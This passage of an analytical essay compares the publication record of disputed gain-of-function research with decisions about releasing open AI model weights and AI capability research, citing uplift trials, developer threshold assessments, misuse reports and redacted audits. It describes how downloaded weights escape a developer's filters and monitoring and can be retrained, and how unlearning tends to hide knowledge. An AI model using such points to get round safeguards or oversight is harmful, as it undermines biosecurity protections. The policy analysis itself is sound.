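Critics also questioned whom Gryphon had interviewed. Relman asked whether its analysts had spoken to scientists who avoid gain-of-function methods. A team member replied that everyone they had interviewed used both those methods and alternatives. Most scientists who used only alternatives had not responded to interview requests. Tom Inglesby, who had criticised several of the disputed papers, told the board that Gryphon's section on benefits was overstated and mainly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research. He wanted a public meeting with vaccine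 manufacturers and surveillance experts.

Gryphon had a partial answer, because its analysts had tried to contact every author who had argued either side and had then checked the arguments themselves. But scientists who do a kind of research probably know more about its uses than about whether a health agency could have managed without it. Nearly four years after the bird flu papers appeared, Christine Grant, a member of the board advising the government, still had to ask the CDC for a list of gain-of-function projects that supported its public health work, together with any missed opportunities. The CDC's Dan Jernigan agreed to provide information.

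### How much research there is

The disputed papers are a tiny part of a large literature. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that scientists published about 7,000 papers between 2000 and mid-2022 on research that made a pathogen stronger or weaker in some respect. The estimate came from a machine-learning search of a database of biomedical articles. Specialists then read a representative sample of 488 papers to see what the research involved.

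About 24% of the papers dealt directly with developing or testing a vaccine. The share was 35% among papers that only weakened a pathogen and 13% among those that only strengthened one, an expected difference because many vaccines are weakened pathogens. Supporters of gain-of-function research would therefore be wrong to cite the 24% as the figure for the disputed kind. Only about 2% of the papers involved infecting ferrets, the animals used in the bird flu experiments.

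These percentages measure what scientists were working on, not what came of it. A paper counted as vaccine-related even if the vaccine failed, while basic research that later helped a vaccine developer counted only if the paper itself described vaccine work. The survey also left out papers in other languages and unpublished industrial research. It covered every kind of pathogen, including many that could never cause a pandemic.

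Schuerger and colleagues found that about 29% of the papers reported both strengthening and weakening a pathogen, often because the scientists could not tell beforehand which would happen. A review before funding will miss some of these results, so the decision about what to publish may be the first chance to consider them.

Scientists then published research on the pandemic faster than anyone could have reviewed it. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) counted articles about COVID-19 from January 2020 to early July 2021. Scientists in the United States contributed to 52,281, those in Britain to 21,600 and those in China to 19,389. The study compared these totals with a score out of 100 for each country's oversight of dual-use research and screening of DNA orders. The United States scored 50 and Britain 33.3. Six of the ten countries with the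 most articles, including China, Italy, India and Germany, scored zero.

Musunuri and colleagues thought that only a small fraction of the research in these totals could help an attacker, and they did not estimate how many papers that was. They were concerned that hardly anyone was checking. Many authors also posted preprints before submitting their work to a journal, and nobody can reliably recall a preprint once other people have copied it.

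### How often journals say no

Journals were not a strong barrier even before preprints became common. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals by scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Of the 155 that replied, about 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and about nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had never heard the term but had handled manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use. The survey is more than a decade old, and more journals may have policies now, but it covers much of the period in which the disputed papers came out.

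Refusals appear to be very rare. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors of disputed gain-of-function papers "almost always opted for full publication", usually after asking the authors for more about their safety measures. One reason is a 1985 presidential directive, under which the US government either classifies basic research or leaves scientists free to publish it. Musunuri and colleagues list four well-known disputes that ended in publication and one, over botulinum, in which the journal left out the sensitive part. They also mention a journal that rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax over security concerns.

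Nobody appears to publish a regular count, across journals, of manuscripts that editors have flagged or refused, so the rate is unknown. Three large British funders began screening grant applications for possible misuse in 2005, but *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* found that little became public about how reviewers made such assessments in practice. A low number of flagged papers could mean that dangerous research is rare or that reviewers seldom recognise it.

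Because journals have published nearly everything, the past 25 years show what happens under open publication. But measuring how much difference publication makes would require a comparison with similar findings that scientists withheld, and there are hardly any.

### What 25 quiet years can show

No known attack or attempted attack has drawn on any of the disputed publications in the about 25 years since the mousepox paper. Al-Qaeda did use published work, but none of the disputed kind. This record does not prove that publishing disputed work is safe.

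Statisticians have a shortcut for records that contain no events, known as the rule of three. If the yearly risk of an event is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of so clean a record, and it works out at roughly 3/*n*. For 25 years it is 3/25, or 12% a year. (The exact calculation gives 11.3%.)

If the event would kill 20 million people, a yearly risk of 12% would mean 2.4 million expected deaths a year. This is an upper limit, not an estimate. The record contains no evidence that the risk is anywhere near 12%, but 25 years without an event is too short a period to rule out a risk a little below that.

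| True yearly risk | Chance of 25 years without an event | Expected deaths a year if an event kills 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 78% | 200,000 |
| 5% | 28% | 1 million |
| 12% | 4% | 2.4 million |

The lack of known misuse is evidence against the most alarming predictions. A 2012 estimate that put the yearly risk of an attack based on the bird flu papers at 20% would have implied only a 4% chance of no attack in the next 14 years. But this evidence hardly helps distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, and for an event this deadly the difference is 180,000 expected deaths a year.

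The lack of known misuse is even less help in judging a single paper. In the example where publication raises the annual risk from 1% to 1.2%, the chance of 25 quiet years is 78% without the paper and 74% with it. The record would have to stay quiet for nearly 1,500 years to be 20 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Gryphon's work on hostile acts at laboratories, which is separate from its work on information, supports the same conclusion. Casagrande calculated that a covert release by someone with access would have to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents. At those rates, most 25-year periods would pass without one.

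### The assumptions behind the limit

The 12% figure holds only if the risk has been constant. If the risk has grown as equipment became cheaper and more people learned to use it, the record from the early 2000s is weak evidence about today's risk. If only the last five years resemble the present, the upper limit rises to about 45%, which is not reassuring. Much of the literature is also recent. The pandemic papers that Musunuri and colleagues counted have been available for five or six years, not 25.

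The figure also assumes that investigators would have detected every event. If they recognise only half of all misuse, the limit doubles to 24%. Missed detection is a serious problem for failed attempts, which can leave no trace, and for secret state programmes. It is less serious for a pandemic, which everyone would notice, although the dispute over COVID-19 shows that people might never agree on how it began.

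Accounting for severity, by contrast, lowers the estimate. The lack of known misuse covers misuse of every kind, most of which would fail or kill far fewer than 20 million people. If one case in a hundred killed 20 million, the upper limit on expected deaths would fall from 2.4 million a year to 24,000. Nobody knows the right proportion, so the multiplication by 20 million is best read as showing that a short record cannot settle the matter, not as a measure of the danger.

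The answer also depends on which papers are counted. If each of the 7,000 papers in the CSET survey counts as one chance for misuse, and none has led to any, the upper limit on the chance of misuse is about 0.04% per paper. If only the bird flu experiments and the five other disputed publications count, as six chances, the limit is 39%. The first figure is too reassuring, because most of the 7,000 papers could not help anyone cause an epidemic. The second covers the publications that people argued about, but six cases are too few to support any conclusion.

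For these reasons, the histories of attackers are more informative than the number of years without known misuse, although the cases of al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo don't show what a skilled group could do with a contagious virus.

### The same test for benefits

The record is also too short to show that publication has no large benefits. A finding about pandemic viruses may be useful only in a pandemic, and there have been two since 2001. Even if no disputed paper made a large difference in either, the chance of a large benefit in the next one could still be as high as 78% by the same 95% standard. Like the 12% limit on attacks, that is an upper limit and not an estimate, so a defender of publication who dismisses the 12% as alarmist cannot rely on the 78%.

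Smaller benefits are also hard to see because the benefits of this research often take a long time to arrive and are difficult to credit to any one source. NSABB attributes this point to John Kadvany, a specialist in decision-making who advised the board in 2016. If a vaccine saved 100,000 lives and drew equally on 500 papers, each paper would have saved 200 people on average, but no official would ever record that a particular paper changed a decision. A search for documented cases would find none, even though the papers had helped save lives.

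But an editor needs to know how much one more paper adds, not the average benefit per paper. If the developers could have managed just as well with 499 papers, no one would have died because the last one was withheld. Gryphon counted no added risk from information that was already available elsewhere, and to be consistent it should count benefits the same way.

Kadvany suggested looking at near-term benefits to science, which are easier to measure than lives saved years later. That would produce more agreement, as GAO's interviews show, but it would answer a less important question.

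## What the record implies for releasing AI model weights

Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo could read published research but lacked the skill to use it. If AI can supply some of that skill, past experience with published papers is a poorer guide to the future. This possibility matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify.

### Two trials of AI help for novices

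The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks, and were told what to achieve but not how. Three core tasks served as a harmless proxy for the skills needed to make a virus.

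*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on biology work that can be done at a computer. The team came mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the company Scale AI. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered six sets of hard biology questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one longer problem each. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

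| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: finished the core set of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Laboratory: finished the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Computer: estimated accuracy across all tasks | just over 17% | about 5% |
| Computer: score on a hard virology test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Computer: score on a problem where everyone received the key paper | 53.4% | 58.2% |

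The laboratory result is less reassuring than the first row suggests. Only nine people finished the core set, four with AI and five without, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range included no effect. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

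There are also reasons to discount the computer result somewhat. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. Novices with AI beat specialists on three of the four tests that both groups took, but the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

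Both results can be true because the trials measured different things. The computer tests scored answers, whereas participants in the laboratory had eight weeks to look things up and often struggled to carry out the work. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show hand movements. Novices also struggle to recognise a wrong answer, which can waste days in a laboratory. Even on the computer tasks, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

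For the problem in the last row of the table, everyone received the publication that explained the method, and AI gave no advantage. The result is less reliable because the instructions contained a mistake and the models refused some requests. But it suggests that part of AI's benefit on the other problems came from finding and explaining the right source, and that people with some technical training don't need that help once they have the source.

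The cell-growing result counts against the view that tacit knowledge needs a human teacher. Specialists had expected novices to struggle without one, yet more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. But the participants did not face some of the problems that defeated Aum. The researchers gave them an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to work in secret or combine the separate tasks into one project.

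Both teams tested models from mid-2025, and developers have long since released stronger ones. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 58% on the hard virology test without human help, while specialists averaged about 22%. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the laboratory trial with a model that strong.

### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

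Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 puts the model above the lower threshold, though the company calls this a cautious assumption rather than a firm finding. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion. Neither model crossed the higher threshold. When Anthropic assessed the earlier Mythos 5 in June, it said that whether the model crossed the higher threshold was much less clear than before, and it thought the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

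In November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it. He quotes an exercise in which teams used the model to write reports in 16 hours. Graders estimated that matching those reports without the model would have taken the teams 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

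The models' weaknesses show that the user's knowledge still matters. The specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 found that its plans were optimistic and that it sometimes guessed at figures. According to Anthropic, people who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. In a defensive exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a fictional engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant-disease specialists, though the specialists noticed a few technical problems the others missed. AI had helped the general biologists nearly match the specialists, but helping a beginner match a trained biologist is harder.

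Anthropic made these judgements about its own products. It sells access to models that people can't download, so it benefits if governments and customers think such models are too dangerous to give away. It also has a reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed the higher threshold, since that could make the model harder to sell. Neither interest shows that the judgements are wrong, but outsiders would have more reason to trust them if Anthropic had said in advance what evidence would change its mind.

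### How weights differ from papers

Nobody can recall a paper or a set of weights once other people have copies, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can change its restrictions later. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it cut the number of blocks by about 85% but kept them for areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Running the model itself let Anthropic start with rules that were too strict and relax them later, and it could also have tightened them again.

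A model can make a paper useful to more people by explaining it to those who couldn't otherwise understand it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the model increases absorption capacity, and it does so for everything already in print. Gryphon Scientific counted no remaining risk from methods that were already public, but a model that teaches well enough could make a paper from 2005 more dangerous without anyone publishing new biology. Publication helps people of middling ability most, and that group would then include some who previously had too little training. In the laboratory trial this effect was modest at most, but models are improving and the old papers remain available.

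People can also alter weights after release. The protections that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 include filters that check conversations as they happen, controls on who may bypass those filters, and rapid fixes when someone finds a way around them. These protections work because the company runs the model, so they are lost when someone else downloads and runs it. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further for purposes its developer had ruled out. Unlike a reviewer, who sees exactly what a paper's readers will get, a developer testing an open-weight model has to guess how others will change it.

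A company that runs a model itself can also see some of the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to help develop rocket guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. If the company's account is right, this case meets the standard for documented misuse set for papers. The disputed biology papers have led to no such documented case in 25 years, but publishers can't see how readers use what they publish.

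The biological cases are less clear. Anthropic described five and banned the accounts, according to Fox Business (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*). It could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because work that leads to vaccines can look the same as work that leads to weapons (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Some of the accounts may have belonged to ordinary scientists.

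Another case shows the limits of this kind of monitoring. A researcher in China, whom Anthropic linked to military institutes, used Claude to build targeting software and connected it to a second model running on a private network. Anthropic could close the account but had no control over the second model. People can use open weights without leaving any trace outside their own computers, so a lack of known misuse would be even weaker evidence of safety for open weights than it is for the disputed papers.

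Weights also serve more purposes than papers. *Science* could have printed the bird flu finding without the methods. A developer has no comparable way to remove information about viruses from a model, because students, doctors and vaccine designers need much of the same information. Few people ever had a use for the horsepox paper, but people can use a general model to write software, translate documents and help diagnose patients, so withholding it would deny them far more benefits.

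In the break-even example, the threat of natural epidemics greatly lowered the bar for publication. That argument is weaker for releasing AI weights, because fraud and computer attacks have no natural equivalent. Biology is a partial exception, because a model that speeds up vaccine design also helps against natural epidemics. But vaccine designers can get much of that help from a model that a company runs for them, so only the extra help from having the weights counts in favour of releasing them.

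### What openness adds

That extra help can be considerable. AI safety researchers need to look inside a model, change it and see what happens, which companies rarely let outsiders do with closed models. Researchers with a downloaded copy can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, even if its developer has withdrawn it. Much of what outsiders know about how well safeguards hold up comes from work on open weights.

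Defenders also have practical reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and a DNA manufacturer can run one without sharing confidential orders. Both can adapt the model to their work, and nobody can cut off their access or change the terms of use partway through a project. When Fable 5 launched, it blocked almost all biology questions, even from people studying how to stop epidemics.

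Keeping models closed also lets a few companies decide who may use an important technology and for what. The history of biology gives this objection some support. A company that vets applicants will miss people who could have used the model well, just as nobody in January 2020 could have listed everyone who needed the coronavirus genome.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known version of this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that open models spread power, encourage innovation and let outsiders check developers' claims. They also argued that critics should have been measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing sources allow. Most of the studies they reviewed had not compared a model with the internet or other tools, so nobody could tell how much risk the model had added.

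### The gap between open and closed models

Marginal risk depends heavily on what people can already download. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Companies elsewhere are also releasing large models. In October, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

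Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. If Ergo is also no better than existing open models at biology, withholding it would have protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have downloaded a rival. But coding scores are only a rough guide to ability in biology, because a model can be ordinary at programming and unusually good at explaining laboratory work, depending on its training data.

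OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk directly before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers set out to make the larger model as capable in biology as they could, assuming a determined attacker would do the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and only slightly more capable than existing open models. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models partly because of these results. This is a better test than a journal normally applies to a paper, because it covers what people could do with the release as well as what it contains.

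A low marginal risk can mislead for the same reason that Gryphon's low figure for influenza could. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, and each release raises the yearly risk of an attack by 5% over the level left by the one before. Each company could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they would have raised the risk by 63%. To catch this, a regulator has to compare new models with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with last month's releases.

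The first open model to reach a new level of ability deserves the closest attention, because later developers can cite it to justify their own releases. One such model may already have been released. Zhang and colleagues note that trials with novices helped persuade Anthropic to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Open models trail by months rather than years, so people can probably now download ones that know at least as much biology. No attack is known to have resulted, but one year without an attack is weak evidence. The method that gave an upper limit of about 12% on the yearly chance of an attack from a 25-year record gives a limit of 95% from a single year.

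The gap also limits what closed developers can achieve by restricting their models. If a comparable open model appears eight months later, the restriction delays access to those capabilities by eight months, much less than the two years Microsoft's group spent on the flaw in DNA screening. The delay mainly helps defenders who had already started work when the closed model came out.

### Removing dangerous knowledge, testing and staging

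Developers have several options between full release and none. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data suits open weights best, because the model still lacks that knowledge after someone downloads it. Trying to delete the knowledge after training works less well. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites research in which many such methods hid the knowledge instead of removing it.

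O'Brien and colleagues tested the earlier approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data for fairly small models. The models then did much worse on questions about that subject, with no apparent loss in others, and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge far longer than models protected in other ways. But a filtered model could still use hazardous information that a user gave it. The protection is therefore weakest for published research, including all the disputed papers that appeared in full.

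Filtering is also imprecise. A developer has to decide in advance which knowledge is dangerous, but the mousepox result surprised even the researchers who found it. A filter broad enough to catch unexpected dangers would also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. They could use an unfiltered version under supervision, but then they would not benefit from the open release.

Testing before release sacrifices less usefulness, but it helps only if the developer is willing to act on the result. For open weights, the test has to cover what a capable person could turn the model into, as OpenAI's did, and it has to be able to produce a result the developer doesn't want. That is hard to achieve, since the laboratory trial took 153 people and eight weeks and still could not reliably detect a doubling. Companies release new models every few months, so they will mostly rely on quicker computer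 tests, which probably overstate how much a novice could do in a laboratory.

Staged release gives outsiders time to find problems before the final release. OpenAI released GPT-2, the model whose disputed release prompted Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, in four sizes between February and November 2019. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before releasing the largest. In hindsight, that model was too weak to be very dangerous, so the episode is better evidence that staged release is workable than that it prevents harm. A developer can also offer a model as a service before releasing the weights, which would help it learn how people try to misuse the model, though patient attackers could wait for the weights.

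### Vetted access

Vetted access suits dangerous knowledge that has important uses, but it works only until the developer releases the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. Managed access to one paper's data took a special arrangement between a journal and a non-profit, but a company that runs a model can build such access into an ordinary product.

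Wybitul argues that some such system is unavoidable, because the same question about a virus may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and a filter can't tell which from the words alone. He proposes that developers sort sensitive knowledge into categories and require more proof as the danger rises, from an identity check to a biosafety certificate. Even a crude version that required checks for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries, he estimates, so most users would never notice it.

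He acknowledges that his proposal has drawbacks. Companies would hold records linking people's names to sensitive questions, which governments or thieves might want. Scientists in countries without the right certificates could lose access. Vetting also doesn't stop a trusted insider, such as the one the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Vetting is still better than refusing everyone, because it gives scientists who would otherwise get no answer a way to ask.

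### Specialised biology models

Some of the most useful AI models in biology are trained on genetic sequences or protein structures rather than built as chatbots. Scientists use them to predict what a change to a sequence or structure will do, or to design new ones. Academic groups develop many of these models and often release the weights, as is customary in their field. A beginner would get little from most of them, because asking a useful question and judging the result take training. They are more likely to extend what a skilled team can do, so the failures of al-Qaeda and Aum are weak evidence about the models' risks.

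The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, filtered the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight genetic model it announced in 2025, to exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This reduced the model's ability with such viruses, but the developers could not stop others from training it further. Carter and Butchello propose managed access, which would let scientists use an unfiltered model without giving everyone access to it.

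The US government has chosen to monitor this work without restricting it. The July 2026 policy exempts nearly all computational research, so it doesn't require a review before scientists release a model that designs new biological agents. But anyone who wants federal money to build one of those designs must follow the policy's rules.

The distinction is reasonable, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and a review of every biological model would also cover much ordinary medical research. But the policy applies to people who seek federal grants, which an attacker would not do. It therefore places no check on attackers from the free release of a design tool until they order the material to use it.

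To close that gap, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and others signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep records of them, Nextgov reports. They warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". The request is sensible, even though it puts the burden on another industry, because screening works against people using any model, open or closed, and against people who learned from a paper.

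### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about who gains from publication carries over best. Releasing an open model adds little for a state laboratory with its own experts, and perhaps little so far for someone with no laboratory experience. It adds most for people in between, such as a group with one or two biologists but no specialist to consult. Neither of the 2026 trials studied people like that. Participants with the background of al-Qaeda's Yazid Sufaat, who had a bachelor's degree and some laboratory knowledge, would have been more informative than most of the undergraduates.

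The failure of past weapons programmes is less reassuring when applied to AI models. Those groups failed when a reader who got stuck had to find an expert willing to help, and al-Zawahiri could not find a good one. A model can answer some of the questions he wanted a specialist for, without his having to recruit or pay anyone. It cannot yet do the laboratory work or keep a frightened, secretive group working together. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that what stopped a group in 2001 would stop a similar one now.

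Keeping a model's weights secret also harms defenders less than secrecy did with biology papers. Withholding the botulinum sequence harmed defenders because they got nothing while they waited, but a company can give vetted scientists nearly all of a closed model's abilities on the first day. Secrecy mainly harms people the company turns away and researchers who need to examine the weights themselves.

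People who accept all this still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some models would soon be too dangerous to release and that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. Zhang and colleagues go further in one respect, because they want developers either to show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger protections before making them widely available. That would apply to closed models too, since nearly 90% of their participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

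On the other side, Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added risk before anyone restricts open models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly advised the government in July 2024 to monitor open-weight models and be ready to act, but not to restrict them yet. Hong and colleagues' results give this position some support, though they warn against treating a trial of mid-2025 models as an estimate of the worst case. They want policy to change as new trials come in.

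The burden of proof should probably depend on the model. The case for release is strong when a model is clearly no more capable in biology than those already available, because withholding it would give up real benefits and deny attackers very little. If a model would be the first open one at a new level of capability, there are no years without incident to use as evidence, and a mistaken release could not be undone. Its developer has good reason to delay release until a test shows what trained people could do with the model after altering it, and to offer vetted access in the meantime.

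## What the record implies for publishing AI capability research

A company can keep a model's weights secret and still publish how it trained the model, what it discovered with the model, or how well the model did on a test of dangerous skills. All of this is capability research, which makes AI systems more capable or shows what they can do. The three kinds of publication carry different risks, and each resembles a different part of the biological record.

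| Publication | Closest biological case | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| A method that makes models stronger | The Western genetics papers that the Soviet weapons programme needed | Few readers can afford to use it, and its inventor can profit from secrecy |
| A harmful result that a model found, such as a flaw in encryption | The flaw in DNA screening, or a bird flu paper if no fix exists | No natural threat adds to the case for publishing |
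| A measurement or warning of what models can do | The mousepox press release and the mirror-bacteria appeal | The ability already exists, and the developer can often act at once |

The comparison with biology is weakest for training methods. A dangerous biology paper mainly helps people of middling ability, but training a leading model almost always takes a great many expensive chips, so the readers who gain most are rival companies and governments. The harm is also indirect. Rivals build stronger models sooner, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare for them. Investigators could not trace a later attack to a training technique, so the earlier test for documented misuse would almost never detect this harm.

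### GPT-2 and the borrowed rules

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it described the model publicly but released only the smallest of the four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or mass-produce abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the next nine months. While releasing the larger versions one by one, the company arranged for four outside research groups to study the model, either under legal agreements that took extensive negotiation or through a secure interface. The groups examined the model's biases, whether readers believed its text, how extremists might use it and how to detect its output.

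Students had repeated the work before the nine months were over. One student in Munich decided against publishing his copy after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University released a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer work because OpenAI had already described the model and released a smaller version.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it, which it attributed to press coverage of the announcement. The discussion had died down by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that they had built anything. This is a documented but mild attention hazard. Al-Qaeda's leaders had also noticed biological weapons because of public warnings, but they had a budget and tried to hire a specialist. OpenAI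 acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

Many prominent researchers criticised the decision to hold back the larger versions. One called it either futile or a way to create hype, according to Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought the field should borrow from biology and computer security, which already had institutions for handling dangerous findings. They also pointed out that AI researchers had never published everything. Most left out some of the data or code needed to repeat their work, often for practical or commercial reasons.

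Their most useful suggestion was to treat a release as separate decisions about what to publish, when, and to whom. They also proposed looking for risks before a project starts, as medical ethics committees do. They recognized that this would be harder in AI, where researchers often develop general abilities with no particular use in mind. By contrast, a virologist who proposes to make a virus spread more easily can say what the experiment is for.

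In 2022, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* reported that software for designing safe drugs could also propose highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, and his colleagues did the work after a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to consider how someone might misuse its technology. They withheld details of the work when they published. They made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would have been as toxic as the software predicted. The omissions probably would not have stopped a specialist, but the paper's warning, like that of the poliovirus paper, did not depend on the details of the work.

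### Methods and the redacted evidence on Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (plausibly about 1.3 to 3 times as fast) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

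Readers got these conclusions without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed that evidence under its right to remove non-public information. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers about redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the missing parts included the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further.

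Anthropic's reason is credible. Knowing which methods work could save a rival months of experiments, and if faster progress is dangerous, so is helping rivals speed up. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. A mistake in METR's reasoning could go uncorrected because outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, just as Stephen Arnon's mistaken claim about botulinum antitoxin went uncorrected for years because other laboratories could not get the material to test it.

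An earlier document shows how much a report's public version can leave out. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and a higher figure was considered plausible. METR had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without METR's access, the public would not have known of any reason to question Anthropic's account.

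Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so the filing does not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, calling the missing information highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case against publication but saw no reason to deny the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced his concern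 that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Paul Keim drew the same distinction between publishing and confidential sharing in the botulinum case. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, and it clearly needs the evidence. The evidence might leak, and other legislatures would ask for copies too, but those are reasons to agree on terms for sharing it. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full report too, and supports using a subpoena to get it.

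### Harmful results and the cryptography statement

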